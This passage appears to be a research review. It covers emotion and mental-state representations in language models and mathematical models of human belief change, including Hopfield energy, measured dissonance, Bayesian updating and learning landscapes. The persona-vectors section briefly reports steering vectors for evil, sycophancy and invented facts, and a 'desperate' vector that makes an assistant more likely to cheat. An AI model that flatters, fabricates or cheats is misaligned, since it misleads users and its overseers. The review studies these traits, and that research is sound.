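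In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) reports an apparent failure to replicate. In small open models, even opposite emotions such as happy and sad had positive cosine similarity, and Jeong suggests that such models may lack the capacity to organise emotions by valence. A difference in method could also explain the result, because Jeong subtracted the average for neutral text, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average for all emotions. Subtracting the neutral average can leave happy and sad similar, because both differ from neutral text in the same way. Subtracting the average for all emotions removes what they have in common, as it did for the items in the values questionnaire, so some similarities have to be negative.

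Jeong's steering results were more positive. In nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, a separate emotion classifier detected the intended change in 37 of 40 cases. Stronger steering made several of the models repeat themselves or produce nonsense. Van der Ben and colleagues did no steering, so their results show that two models arrange emotions by valence but don't show whether the models use this arrangement.

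### Whether the space is curved

In Russell's circle, a neutral state is at the centre. Some psychologists instead place it at the bottom of a V, because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions both tend to be arousing. If pleasantness is the first coordinate and arousal the second, with joy at (1, 1), neutral at (0, 0) and anger at (−1, 1), the straight line from joy to anger is 2 units long, but the path along the V is 2.83. Steering in a straight line could then give a model activations that no real text produces, as it did when Sarfati and colleagues steered between the means of two lists of numbers.

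In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) looked for this shape using Reddit comments that people had labelled as neutral or with any of 27 emotions. They asked models to name the emotion in each comment and kept the activations for correct answers. For each pair of emotions, they trained a probe to tell the two apart and used its accuracy as a measure of distance, so emotions that were easy to separate counted as far apart.

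A two-dimensional map of these distances had roughly the expected V shape. It matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than chance in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B, 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B and 34 of 80 layers of Llama-3-70B. To test for curvature, Choi and Weber compared maps based on straight-line distances with maps based on paths through neighbouring emotions. The path-based maps preserved neighbourhoods clearly better in one dimension, but there was almost no difference in two or more. The researchers conclude that the space is modestly curved but that straight directions remain a good approximation.

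The three models named the right emotion only 14% to 21% of the time, so the map describes only the comments that were easy for a model to classify. Two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B, gave too few correct answers to analyse.

Steering Llama-3-70B had mixed results. Three people rated the valence and coherence of 80 generated sentences from 1 to 10, without knowing how the researchers had produced them. Steering directly towards joy gave an average of 7.9 for valence and 8.7 for coherence. Steering towards anger gave 1.1 and 2.5. Much of the angry text was garbled, and about 40% of its recognisable words were expletives, so the low valence may be partly because the model had stopped working properly.

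Choi and Weber tried to prevent this by steering towards neutral first and then towards anger, which should follow the V. Coherence was 2.4, no better than before. This is weak evidence for or against curvature, because the researchers may have just added the two vectors, which would have moved the activations in a single straight line without passing through neutral.

### Desires and intentions in dialogue

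The method for finding emotion vectors works partly because "afraid" makes sense without naming what is feared. Averaging over 100 topics removes what each character was afraid of and leaves what the fearful stories have in common. The object matters more for desires and intentions. Someone bargaining with a camper needs to know that the camper wants firewood, and a direction for wanting in general would not include what the camper wants.

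In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) tried to decode particular beliefs, desires and intentions from dialogues. In one set of dialogues, two people divide food, water and firewood for a trip, and the model has to work out, for example, whether each person's desire for water is high, medium or low. The researchers ran a dialogue through one copy of a model and transferred its activations at a chosen layer to a second copy, which was given the question but not the dialogue. If the second copy answers correctly, the activations must have contained the information it needed.

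The model usually answered incorrectly from the transferred activations. With Llama-3-8B, the best layers averaged 26% accuracy for beliefs, 39% for desires and 16% for intentions. The baseline, presumably the same model answering from the dialogue itself, scored 23%, 42% and 15%. Scores were higher on a set of persuasion dialogues, but there too the transferred activations often did no better than the baseline.

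Accuracy was highest in the first few layers and fell steeply in later ones, so Li, Shi and Deng conclude that early layers contain most of the information about mental states. But activations in the first layers are still close to the words, so the second copy may have received something like the dialogue and worked out the answer on its own. It may have failed with later layers only because it couldn't process activations from so deep in the network. The method therefore doesn't locate a desire the way swapping activations located the answer in false-belief stories.

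The researchers also report that, for one speaker in the persuasion dialogues, the score for belief peaks at layer 2, desire at layer 4 and intention at layer 6. They compare this with stages in human thinking, but the peaks are too small to support the comparison, since each is about one percentage point higher than the score at another nearby layer.

CoSToM steers by training small additions to the early layers until the second copy can decode the correct mental states, rather than by adding a fixed vector. This training raised accuracy for the first negotiator's desires at layer 24 from 2% to 51%. The result shows that training can make desires easier to decode, but it doesn't show that the original model represented them that way.

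The training improved the model's replies, raising human raters' average score for understanding the other person from 0.17 to 0.49 out of 1 and for negotiation strategy from 0.46 to 0.60. The first gain may partly reflect style, because the scoring rules gave zero to any reply without psychological wording. A negotiator who offered the firewood could lose marks for not mentioning that the other person wanted it. The gain in strategy is therefore better evidence that the training helped.

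The evidence for representing desires and intentions as directions is much weaker than the evidence for emotion. Several groups have found valence in different models, and adding an emotion vector changes behaviour in mostly predictable ways. CoSToM decodes desires and intentions about as well as its baseline does, and it identifies no direction that would turn a wish for firewood into a wish for water. The vectors that ToMnet and similar networks learn from behaviour do help predict what an agent will do, but those networks were built for that purpose.

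### Plans and character traits

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model's activations represented "rabbit" as a possible ending before it wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. The representation shaped the words leading up to the rhyme, much as an intention organises the steps towards a goal. This plan covers only a single word, so it gives little indication of how a model might represent a goal that takes hours to reach.

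Character traits are more like emotions than desires or intentions, since "sycophantic" doesn't need an object. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) made vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts in two open models. They gave each model opposing instructions, such as to behave in an evil way or to avoid doing so, and subtracted the average activations for one set of answers from those for the other. When they trained the models further on various datasets, the shift in activations along a trait's vector correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the model then showed that trait. These vectors describe the model's own tendencies as an assistant, unlike the states in CoSToM, which belong to the people in the dialogue.

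The two may still have a common origin. Sofroniew and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues, who found that a model's default assistant persona was a blend of character types learned during pretraining. This would help explain why a "desperate" vector taken from stories about other people can make the assistant more likely to cheat.

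## Belief change as a search for consistency

Most of the vectors described so far record a mental state at one moment. Psychologists and physicists have also modelled how a person's inconsistent beliefs change. In these models, a vector contains one number for each belief the person reports, and the model changes the numbers to make the beliefs more consistent. The simplest versions keep the links between beliefs fixed.

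### The energy of a set of beliefs

Let s_i be 1 if a person accepts belief i and −1 if they reject it. The link J_ij is positive if beliefs i and j support each other, negative if they conflict and 0 if they are unrelated. The energy of the whole set is

E = −Σ J_ij s_i s_j

where the sum counts each pair once. Two beliefs with a positive link lower the energy when the person accepts both or rejects both. With a negative link, they lower it when the person accepts only one. Psychologists who use this formula treat high energy as cognitive dissonance.

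Physicists first used such formulas for magnets, and John Hopfield applied one to memory in 1982. In a Hopfield network, the units change one at a time. In terms of beliefs, the pressure on belief i from all the others is

h_i = Σ J_ij s_j

The person accepts the belief if h_i is positive and rejects it if h_i is negative. Changing s_i to a new value s_i′ changes the energy by

ΔE = −(s_i′ − s_i) h_i

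Suppose someone rejects a belief that their other beliefs support, so that s_i is −1 and h_i is 2. Accepting it changes the energy by −(1 + 1) × 2 = −4. The rule only changes a belief when its sign disagrees with h_i, so the energy can never rise. The number of possible combinations of beliefs is also finite, so the changes must eventually stop. An attractor is a combination where they stop, and its basin is the set of starting points that lead to it.

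*Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) sets out the conditions the proof needs. The links must be symmetric, meaning that two linked beliefs influence each other equally. If belief A tends to match belief B while B tends to differ from A, every change in one causes the other to change, and they never settle. The beliefs must also change one at a time. If two beliefs that support each other start out opposed and both change at once, they swap values and remain opposed, and this can repeat forever. Even when the conditions hold, the person may get stuck at a local minimum, where no single change lowers the energy but changing several beliefs together would.

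Hopfield chose the links so that stored memories would be attractors. In one of Dehghani's simulations, a network of 400 units stored 18 patterns and recovered one exactly after 28% of its units were reversed. Stauffer, Grabowicz and Hołyst (2007), in *Opinion Dynamics with Hopfield Neural Networks*, stored two patterns representing two opinions and let simulated people copy parts of each other's networks. Two people always agreed if they copied at least 97% of the time. With less copying, the constant exchange could prevent either of them from reaching an opinion.

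People don't always make their beliefs more consistent, so many models add noise. The probability of changing a belief is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(ΔE/T))

where T is the temperature. Near zero, the person almost always makes changes that lower the energy. At very high temperatures, every change has a probability of about 0.5, whatever it does to the energy.

### Three beliefs

As an example, suppose the three beliefs are that vaccines are safe, that they are effective and that scientists are trustworthy, and that all three links between them equal 1. Accepting all three gives an energy of −3, the lowest possible, and so does rejecting all three. Someone who accepts the first two but distrusts scientists, (+, +, −), has an energy of −(1 − 1 − 1) = 1. Dropping the distrust would lower the energy by 4. If this person reconsiders it, they drop it with probability 0.98 at a temperature of 1 and 0.73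 at a temperature of 4. Over a long period, they would accept all three beliefs or reject all three 95% of the time at the lower temperature and 48% at the higher one, compared with 25% by chance.

The same person might instead reconsider whether vaccines are safe first. One of their other beliefs supports vaccine safety and the other opposes it, so the pressures cancel and they change their mind with probability 0.5. If they do, the belief that vaccines are effective is now the odd one out, and they may drop it next. With beliefs picked at random and a temperature near zero, they end up accepting all three beliefs two-thirds of the time and rejecting all three the rest of the time. The model predicts that they will change, but the outcome depends on which belief they reconsider first.

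Reversing one link makes full consistency impossible, a situation physicists call frustration. Rodriguez, Bollen and Ahn (2016), in *Collective Dynamics of Belief Evolution under Cognitive Coherence and Social Conformity*, give the example of Alice, a football fan whose favourite team, the Eagles, is accused of match fixing. The Eagles have a positive link to football and, because of the accusation, to match fixing, while football and match fixing have a negative link. If Alice approves of football and the Eagles but condemns match fixing, the energy is −(1 − 1 + 1) = −1. No combination of attitudes gives a lower energy, because satisfying both positive links would require her to have the same attitude to football and match fixing, while the negative link requires those attitudes to differ.

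In Rodriguez and colleagues' own model, the links are the beliefs, so Alice can resolve the conflict by deciding that the accusation is false. A model with fixed links leaves her in conflict whatever she decides. *Emergence of Stereotypes and Affective Polarization from Belief Network Dynamics* (2026), like Rodriguez and colleagues' model, describes people who change the associations between concepts.

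### A test on genetically modified food and vaccines

Dalege and van der Does (2022), in *Using a cognitive network model of moral and social beliefs*, tested whether people with more dissonance change their beliefs more. They surveyed 979 Americans who had expressed at least slight doubt about the safety of genetically modified (GM) food or childhood vaccines. Twelve questions covered moral concerns, such as whether GM food is natural or good for the environment. Eight more asked what percentage of doctors, scientists, family and friends, or other groups consider GM food or vaccines safe. Participants answered all 20 questions four times over about a month. Between the second and third times, most read a short message citing the US National Academies, which had found no evidence of harm. A control group read no message.

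The researchers had to estimate the links between beliefs from people's answers. For each belief, they first removed the differences between people's usual answers and any changes over time that everyone shared. They then calculated partial correlations, which measure how far two beliefs vary together after accounting for all the others. This produced one network for GM food and one for vaccines, each with the same links for everyone who answered about that topic. The strongest link, a partial correlation of 0.30, was between people's estimates of how many doctors and how many scientists consider GM food safe.

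Each person's dissonance was

H = Σ ω_ij |b_i − b_j|

where ω_ij is the link and the beliefs b_i and b_j range from −1 to 1. A link of 0.30 between beliefs of 0.8 and −0.4 contributes 0.30 × 1.2 = 0.36. Unlike the energy formula, this one doesn't favour extreme beliefs. Two neutral beliefs fit together as well as two strong ones that match. In a preprint of the study, Dalege and van der Does (2021) had used the product of the beliefs instead, and dissonance then correlated at only 0.12 (GM food) and 0.16 (vaccines) with how much people's moral beliefs changed.

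In the published version, dissonance before the message correlated at 0.24 with how much a person's average belief changed by the next set of answers, accounting for about 6% of the variation in that change. Over the following ten days, the correlation was 0.13. The estimated links contributed modestly. In a separate comparison, setting them all to 1 lowered the correlation from 0.22 to 0.16 for the first period and made no reliable difference for the second.

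Dissonance also fell while people were answering the questions and reading the message, as the model predicts. But dissonance predicted change equally well in the control group, which received no new information. Dalege and van der Does suggest that answering the questions was enough to draw attention to inconsistencies. Careless answering could also explain this result, since people who answer almost at random will seem inconsistent and give different answers the next time. The advantage of the estimated links is weak evidence against this explanation, because random answers shouldn't depend on which beliefs have strong links.

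Although the message was about safety, only about 62% of participants became more accepting on average, and 38% became more sceptical. The model did not predict the direction of change, which is unsurprising because reversing every belief leaves all the products s_i s_j and all the differences |b_i − b_j| the same. Full acceptance and full rejection therefore have equal dissonance, and something outside the links has to favour one of them.

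In an exploratory analysis, the direction of change depended partly on people's initial views. High dissonance about GM food was associated with becoming more negative among participants who began with negative views, and more positive among those who began with positive views. For vaccines, this pattern was clear only among those who began with negative views. This is roughly what we would expect if consistent positions act as attractors, because people would tend to move towards the nearest one.

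It is less clear whether anyone felt this dissonance. The researchers asked participants how at ease, unbothered and comfortable they felt. The answers correlated with calculated dissonance at only 0.06 to 0.20, but at about −0.45 with the beliefs themselves, so people who disliked GM food or vaccines reported more discomfort. Dalege and van der Does conclude that the questions measured general feelings about the topic. That is plausible, but it means the study doesn't link calculated dissonance to the discomfort it is supposed to represent.

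### Adding other people

Dalege, Galesic and Olsson (2024), in *Networks of Beliefs*, extend the approach to social pressure. They distinguish what a person believes, what the person thinks a friend believes, and what the friend really believes. Personal dissonance arises between the person's own beliefs, social dissonance between those and the friend's perceived beliefs, and external dissonance between the friend's perceived and real beliefs. For a change in one of the person's own beliefs, the felt dissonance is

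D = β_pers H_pers + β_soc H_soc

Each β represents how much attention the person pays to that kind of conflict, and acts as an inverse temperature. Suppose accepting a vaccine would lower someone's personal dissonance by 1 but raise their social dissonance by 2, because their friends seem to oppose it. If β_pers is 2 and β_soc is 0.5, D falls by 1. Substituting that change for ΔE/T in the earlier formula gives a probability of 0.73 that they accept the vaccine. If the two β values are swapped, D rises by 3.5 and the probability is 0.03.

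In simulations of two loosely connected communities, strong attention to social and external dissonance led either to extreme agreement across both communities or to opposite extremes in each, depending on small initial differences. Strong attention to personal dissonance produced extreme views within both communities, with less regard for what others thought.

The researchers tested their assumptions in two surveys, of 973 and 669 Americans. People who said consistency mattered to them had more extreme views of GM food and changed them less after an educational message. The model accounts for both this resistance and the change that attention was expected to encourage in the 2022 study. Attention makes people with inconsistent beliefs change quickly, and once they have reached an attractor, it keeps them there. People who cared about agreeing with their friends also thought their friends'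 views were more alike and closer to their own.

Calculated personal dissonance was the best predictor of felt personal dissonance, and calculated social dissonance was the best predictor of felt social dissonance. This is stronger evidence than the 2022 study provided that the calculated quantities correspond to something people notice. But the survey results on attention are correlations. Already being consistent may lead someone with an extreme view to say that consistency matters. People may resemble their friends because they conform to them, or may only assume that their friends agree with them.

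Attention is also hard to separate from link strength, because doubling every link has the same effect as halving the temperature. *A Network Perspective on Attitude Strength* (2017) reports that people more interested in politics had more strongly connected attitudes towards presidential candidates, and that such attitudes were more stable. The more interested people could have been paying more attention or have learned stronger connections. *Equilibrium and dynamics of a three-state opinion model* (2026) uses temperature for any source of randomness, including social agitation. The mathematics is the same under each interpretation, so only a separate measurement can show which is right.

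### Objections to energy as dissonance

A researcher can define the energy of any combination of answers as E = −log p, where p is its probability, even if nobody is trying to reduce anything. Common combinations then have low energy and rare ones have high energy. A combination that 40% of people hold has an energy of 0.92, and one that 10% hold has an energy of 2.30. *Multi-topic belief formation through bifurcations over signed social networks* (2023) gives supporting higher taxes but opposing more immigration as an example of personal dissonance. But these positions don't contradict each other. The combination may be rare because parties seldom offer it, and the few people who hold it may be comfortable with it. Relative dissonance in the Debate.org space has the same weakness.

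Predicting how beliefs change over time is a harder test than fitting answers from a single survey, but it doesn't show what causes the change. People who average what they hear from others would also become more alike, without noticing a contradiction. Brandt and Sleegers (2021), in *Evaluating Belief System Networks as a Theory of Political Belief System Dynamics*, show that a network model reproduces at least six known patterns in political beliefs, including the influence of party cues. This supports the model, although other models might reproduce the same patterns.

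Another problem is that the links usually come from differences between people. People who trust journalists may also tend to trust scientists. Yet when a newspaper exposes a scientific fraud, one reader's trust in journalists may rise as their trust in scientists falls. Brandt and Morgan (2022), in *Between-person methods provide limited insight about within-person belief systems*, found that political beliefs correlated more strongly across people than within one person over time, and that the two correlations sometimes had opposite signs.

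Dalege and van der Does partly avoided this by removing each person's usual answers first. The average correlation for GM food then fell from 0.39 to 0.24, but the pattern of strong and weak correlations hardly changed. This supports their use of a shared network, at least for these topics and over a month, but it doesn't show that any particular participant had the links in that network. Four sets of answers are too few to estimate a separate network for each person.

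Influence may also run in only one direction. In the paper that introduced this approach, Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues (2016) give the example of someone who fears snakes because they believe snakes are dangerous. The fear need not strengthen the belief. The proof about falling energy requires symmetric links, and a network built from correlations always has them because a correlation is the same in both directions. The method therefore assumes the symmetry. The proof does not cover the larger system in *Networks of Beliefs*, which includes one-way links because a friend's real belief affects what a person thinks the friend believes, but not the reverse.

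An experiment could test the direction of influence between beliefs A and B by changing A in one group and measuring B, and changing B in another group and measuring A. The effects might be hard to detect. Orr, Teti and colleagues (2025), in *On the Practical Uses of Mathematical Theory for Attitude Research*, point out that in a simple network close to its attractor, a single reversed belief changes back. It makes a lasting difference only when about half the beliefs are already out of place. They also describe a simulation of an attitude network, based on survey data, that pushed either the most or the least connected belief in a positive direction. The average total scores differed by about 2 points, but the scores in each condition had a standard deviation of about 8.

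People have other ways of dealing with conflict besides changing the beliefs in the model. *Opinion Polarization in Human Communities* (Zafeiris, 2022) lists rejecting the new information and explaining it away. A manager whose product sells badly may decide that the marketing failed, and even that it's a miracle anyone bought the product. The manager then has a new belief but the same opinion of the product. People can also tolerate a conflict. Dalege and colleagues note that scientists learn not to change their scientific beliefs merely because they clash with their moral values, and doubt that all belief change comes from optimising one criterion.

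### From survey networks to learned spaces

In the GM food study, a person's position has 20 coordinates, each the answer to a known question. This makes the space easy to interpret, but a new question can't be added until people have answered it. An embedding such as the one Lee and colleagues trained on Debate.org positions any statement by its wording, but its individual coordinates have no obvious meaning. A network also gives conflicting beliefs a negative link and unrelated beliefs a link of zero, a difference that distance in the embedding doesn't capture.

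The obvious way to connect them is to train a model to predict the links from the wording of the beliefs. This looks feasible, since *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025) found that GPT-4o could reproduce the correlations between people's attitudes, even when the topics had little in common. But these are again correlations across people, so links predicted from them might not describe how one person's beliefs affect each other. Chen and colleagues went further in their wildfire model by combining an energy with a language model's activations, but they used people's actions to adjust the links and didn't test whether residents changed their beliefs to reduce conflict.

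In newer versions of Hopfield networks, units can take any value, and the stored patterns can be vectors from an embedding space. Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025), in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, describe an update that resembles attention in a transformer. The network scores each stored vector by its similarity to the current one, turns the scores into weights, and moves to the weighted average of the stored vectors. Suppose the stored vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a person's beliefs are represented by (0.8, 0.4). The scores are 0.8 and 0.4. With an inverse temperature of 5, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the beliefs move to (0.88, 0.12), and then to about (0.98, 0.02) in the next step.

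If the stored vectors represented common combinations of opinions, such a network would predict where in the space a person with mixed views should move next. Testing this prediction would require repeated answers from the same people, preferably after an experiment had changed one of their beliefs. A single survey, however large, would only show which combinations are common.

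## Belief change as learning from error

In learning models, experience changes the numbers, called parameters, that produce beliefs. These may be the weights of a network, the strengths of connections in a brain or someone's estimate of a quantity. The model compares what it predicted with what happened, then changes the parameters to reduce the error. Energy models instead keep the links between beliefs fixed and change the beliefs until they fit together.

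### When a Bayesian update is a gradient step

Suppose someone thinks that their bus is 2 minutes late on average, and today it is 7 minutes late. Their belief about the average is a bell curve with mean m = 2 and variance v, which measures how unsure they are. The delay on any one day also varies around the average, with variance r = 4. After a delay of x minutes, Bayes' rule gives the new mean

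m′ = m + v/(v + r) × (x − m)

The prediction error, x − m, is 5. A confident passenger (v = 1) corrects a fifth of it and moves their estimate to 3, while an unsure one (v = 4) corrects half of it and moves theirs to 4.5.

Gradient descent gives the same answer if the error is the passenger's surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to today's delay. Their prediction has variance v + r, because they are unsure of the average and the delay varies from day to day. The surprise is therefore

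E = (x − m)² / (2(v + r)) + a constant

Its slope with respect to m is −(x − m)/(v + r). Subtracting v times this slope from m gives the Bayesian formula exactly, so the passenger's uncertainty acts as the learning rate.

Bayes' rule also lowers the variance, to vr/(v + r). The confident passenger's variance falls from 1 to 0.8, so they correct only a sixth of the next error. Someone with a fixed learning rate would keep correcting a fifth of each error, so a delay from ten days ago would have about 11% of the influence of today's. *Online Natural Gradient as a Kalman Filter* (Ollivier, 2017) proves a general version of this result, in which a larger learning rate corresponds to a memory that fades. Giving older delays less weight is sensible if the bus company might have changed its timetable.

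The equivalence is exact only under certain conditions. *Natural Gradient Bayesian Filtering* (2026) shows that one natural gradient step, which takes account of how much a change in the parameters alters the probabilities, reproduces the Bayesian update when observations depend linearly on the hidden quantity and the noise follows a bell curve. *The Bayesian Learning Rule* (Khan and Rue, 2021) also derives the ordinary gradient descent of deep learning from a Bayesian rule, but needs further approximations. A network that learns by gradient descent therefore need not represent its uncertainty, and a programmer usually chooses its learning rate.

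### Agents with five moral weights

*For whom will the Bayesian agents vote?* (Caticha, Cesar and Vicente, 2015) applies this kind of update to simulated people. It draws on moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each agent has a weight ω for each concern, and each issue has a score x on each concern. The agent's opinion is h = Σ ωx, and the agent is in favour if h is positive. With weights of 0.8 for care and 0.2 for loyalty, an issue that scores 1 on care, −1 on loyalty and 0 on the rest gives an opinion of 0.6.

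When an agent hears whether a neighbour is for or against an issue, its weights change by

ω′ = ω − C × ∂E/∂ω

This is the bus formula with five numbers instead of one. C is the agent's uncertainty and E is its surprise at the neighbour's opinion. The update only approximates Bayes' rule, because the agent's belief is no longer an exact bell curve after it hears a yes-or-no opinion.

The agents also allow for a proportion ε of opinions reaching them reversed. If C is 1, the surprise is

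E = −log[ε + (1 − 2ε)Φ(z)]

Here z has the same size as h, and is positive if the neighbour agrees and negative if they disagree. Φ(z) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard bell curve is below z. With ε at 0.2, a neighbour who agrees with a moderate opinion (z = 1) moves the weights by 0.21, and one who disagrees (z = −1) moves them by 0.49. But if the agent's opinion is strong (z = −3), disagreement moves the weights by only 0.01, because a communication error is the more likely explanation. If ε were 0, the same disagreement would move them by 3.28. Someone who distrusts a source can therefore resist its evidence just by following Bayes' rule.

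At first, agreement and disagreement have similar effects on an agent. As it hears more opinions, C falls and disagreement matters more. Caticha and colleagues varied how many opinions agents heard in a formative phase, then fixed their learning rules and let 400 agents influence each other. They compared the resulting opinions with 15,000 moral questionnaires. Agents with little early experience resembled conservatives, and those with more resembled liberals.

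This is weak evidence about how people learn, because the researchers chose the amount of early experience that best fitted each political group. They also scored respondents by their similarity to the average of the most conservative group, so conservatives would have scored high however they had acquired their values. Caticha and colleagues interpret E as the discomfort of disagreement, but they caution that this is a description from outside. A learner could reduce E without being motivated to, just as a falling rock reduces its potential energy.

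### The cost of changing one's mind

A scientist who retracts a favourite hypothesis may lose status, and a politician who breaks with their party may lose allies. Bayes' rule leaves out such costs. Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, include them in a model where a person chooses the new belief q that maximises

F = U(q) + α Σ q(s) log p(o | s) − λ Σ q(s) log[q(s)/p(s)]

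U is how much the person gains from holding the belief, including comfort and acceptance by others. The second term is accuracy, or how well the belief explains the evidence o. The third is a penalty for change, which grows with the distance between the new belief and the old one, p. The weights α and λ set how much accuracy and the penalty matter.

To see how this produces resistance, suppose each possibility s has a fixed appeal u(s), so that U = Σ q(s)u(s). At the maximum, moving a little probability from one possibility to another no longer changes F. Solving for q gives

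q(s) ∝ p(s) × p(o | s)^(α/λ) × exp(u(s)/λ)

When α and λ are both 1 and every possibility has the same appeal, this is Bayes' rule. Suppose a scientist thinks there is a 0.3 probability that their theory is wrong, then gets a result that is six times as likely if it is wrong. Bayes' rule raises the probability to 0.72. If λ is 3, the result counts as only 1.8 times as likely (the cube root of 6), and the probability rises to 0.44. If λ is 1 but the theory being right has an extra appeal of 1, the probability rises to 0.49.

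A high penalty for changing belief (a high λ) would make the scientist slow to accept any evidence, including evidence for the theory, whereas the appeal of being right would make them slow to accept only evidence against it. A higher penalty can also reduce polarisation. If two people start with a belief of 0.5, see neutral evidence and have opposite preferences of strength 1, they end up at 0.73 and 0.27 when λ is 1, but at 0.52 and 0.48 when λ is 10. Hyland and Albarracin found the same tendency in their simulations. When the penalty was low, their simulated agent chose to see welcome evidence, but above a certain penalty it preferred unwelcome evidence that required a smaller change.

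Researchers can't estimate all the parameters from reports of belief, since only the ratios between them affect the result. If all possibilities are equally appealing, someone with λ = 3 and α = 1 responds exactly like someone with λ = 1 and α = ⅓. The first finds it difficult to change beliefs and the second gives the evidence little weight, so telling them apart would require a separate measurement of that difficulty.

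Hyland and Albarracin suggest presenting evidence in small instalments. Moving from 0.3 to 0.72 in two steps, through 0.5, gives a total distance of 0.19, compared with 0.37 directly. But if the person has no preference about what to believe, the formula gives the same final belief however the evidence is divided. If they have a preference, its effect is added at every step, so instalments would move them further towards what they want to believe. The advice needs a model of how the burden of changing a belief builds up over time, which Hyland and Albarracin leave for future work, along with tests on people. They cite research in which American partisans expected far more backlash for dissenting than they received. Resistance can thus be reasonable given the backlash someone expects, even when that expectation is mistaken.

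Ordinary gradient descent already includes a cost of change. Vastola, Gershman and Rajan (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation*, derive it by choosing the change Δθ that minimises

‖Δθ‖² / (2η) + L(θ + Δθ)

where θ is the parameters, L is the error and η is the learning rate. When the error is roughly a straight slope nearby, the best change is −η times the gradient. Halving the learning rate therefore has the same effect as doubling the cost of change. In the bus example, minimising (m′ − m)²/(2v) + (x − m′)²/(2r) gives the Bayesian formula, and the confident passenger pays four times as much as the unsure one for a change of the same size. Slow change is therefore no sign of irrationality in itself.

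### Sudden changes from small corrections

Small corrections can also add up to what looks like a sudden change of mind. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) shows this with deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one table of weights and then by another. A single table could make the same predictions but would learn differently. If a prediction is the product of two weights, the correction to each is proportional to the other. The corrections are therefore tiny when both weights are near zero, grow as the weights grow, and shrink again as the error disappears.

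Saxe and colleagues use the example of a network that learns about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose all four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each has one property of its own, such as flying for the canary. These facts form patterns of different strength, s. What all four have in common has a strength of 2.65, the difference between animals and plants has 1.73, and the difference between canary and salmon has 1. The time needed to learn a pattern is about

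t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

where τ is a constant and ε is the pattern's strength in the network at the start. If ε is 0.01, the three patterns take 2.1, 3.0 and 4.6 times τ. The network learns broad distinctions first because they account for more of the facts.

While learning, the network makes predictions that no example supports. One of the four things flies, so the first pattern gives the salmon a score of 0.25 for flying. Half the animals fly, so the second pattern raises the score to 0.5. The third pattern, which separates the salmon from the canary, brings it back to 0. In practice the stages overlap, and with ε at 0.01 the score peaks at about 0.3. A network with a single table never makes this error.

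Children also tend to learn broad categories before narrow ones, and some say that worms have bones, which nobody is likely to have taught them. The resemblance is only qualitative, and the mistake doesn't show that children learn by gradient descent, since a child could also make it by reasoning that animals have bones. The clearer lesson is that visible change may begin after a long delay without any unusual event, because learning was speeding up all along.

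### Whether people get stuck in valleys

Learning can be pictured as moving downhill on a landscape where each location is a possible set of parameters and height is error. In *Canalization and plasticity in psychopathology*, Carhart-Harris, Chandaria and colleagues (2023) use this picture to explain mental illness. They propose that people develop ways of thinking and behaving in response to adversity, and that these become too entrenched to change when circumstances do. They compare this process, canalization, to a river carving its own bed. In their landscape, height is free energy, a measure of surprise or uncertainty, and steeper valleys represent more confident beliefs. They also propose that psychedelic drugs, combined with psychological support, can loosen such beliefs, much as heating a metal makes it easier to reshape.

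A belief in a steep valley can still change. The confident bus passenger's valley is four times as sharply curved as the unsure one's, but if the bus is 7 minutes late every day, the confident passenger's estimate still reaches 4.5 after four days and 6.5 after 36. Someone in a local minimum, however, can get stuck because no small change would reduce their error.

Juliani, Safron and Kanai (2024), in *Deep CANALs*, separate these problems by distinguishing two landscapes, one for the brain's activity as it interprets a situation and one for the connections that change through learning. For example, someone might interpret a friend's silence as rejection because their thoughts easily settle into that pattern. If they still do so after years of evidence that the friend likes them, the problem is in learning. Juliani and colleagues compare the first problem to overfitting, when a network responds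 badly to unfamiliar situations, and the second to plasticity loss, when it becomes less able to learn. They add that too little canalization can also cause illness. Carhart-Harris, Zeifman and colleagues (2026), in *On the meaning of "plasticity" in neuroscience and mental health research*, point out that changes in the brain can make a person less able to change, as when learning strengthens an addiction.

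Drawings of these landscapes have only two horizontal dimensions, which may make traps look more common than they are. At a level point, the ground can curve up or down in each direction, and a local minimum has to curve up in all of them. If each direction were equally likely to curve either way, a quarter of level points would be local minima in two dimensions, but fewer than one in a thousand would be in ten dimensions. Most of the others would be saddle points, which have at least one way down.

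Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) review a more careful version of this argument for random landscapes in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*. The higher the error at a level point, the more directions lead down from it, so local minima tend to have close to the lowest possible error. They found a similar pattern in small networks trained on images. *Dynamics in Deep Classifiers Trained with the Square Loss* notes that gradient descent can still encounter local minima with nonzero error.

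People may seem trapped even when there is a way down, because the descent can be very slow. The argument that there is a way down relies on having many dimensions, and the brain has enough if each connection counts as one, as in *Optimal plasticity for memory maintenance during ongoing synaptic change*. But suppose the error along one direction is −y², the learning rate is 0.01 and y starts at 0.001. Each step increases y by 2%, so it takes about 350 steps to reach 1. Dauphin and colleagues note that such plateaus can give the illusion of a local minimum, and for a person in therapy, a plateau that lasts for years may be as bad as a real minimum.

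The argument also concerns only how low the error is. Someone who expects rejection may keep people at a distance and then be rejected, so their prediction has low error. Carhart-Harris and colleagues hold that the patterns of mental illness do reduce uncertainty, so finding a low point wouldn't mean the person was well. People also affect what they learn from. Someone who avoids dogs out of fear never finds out that most dogs are harmless, so they have no error to correct, and the shape of the landscape makes no difference.

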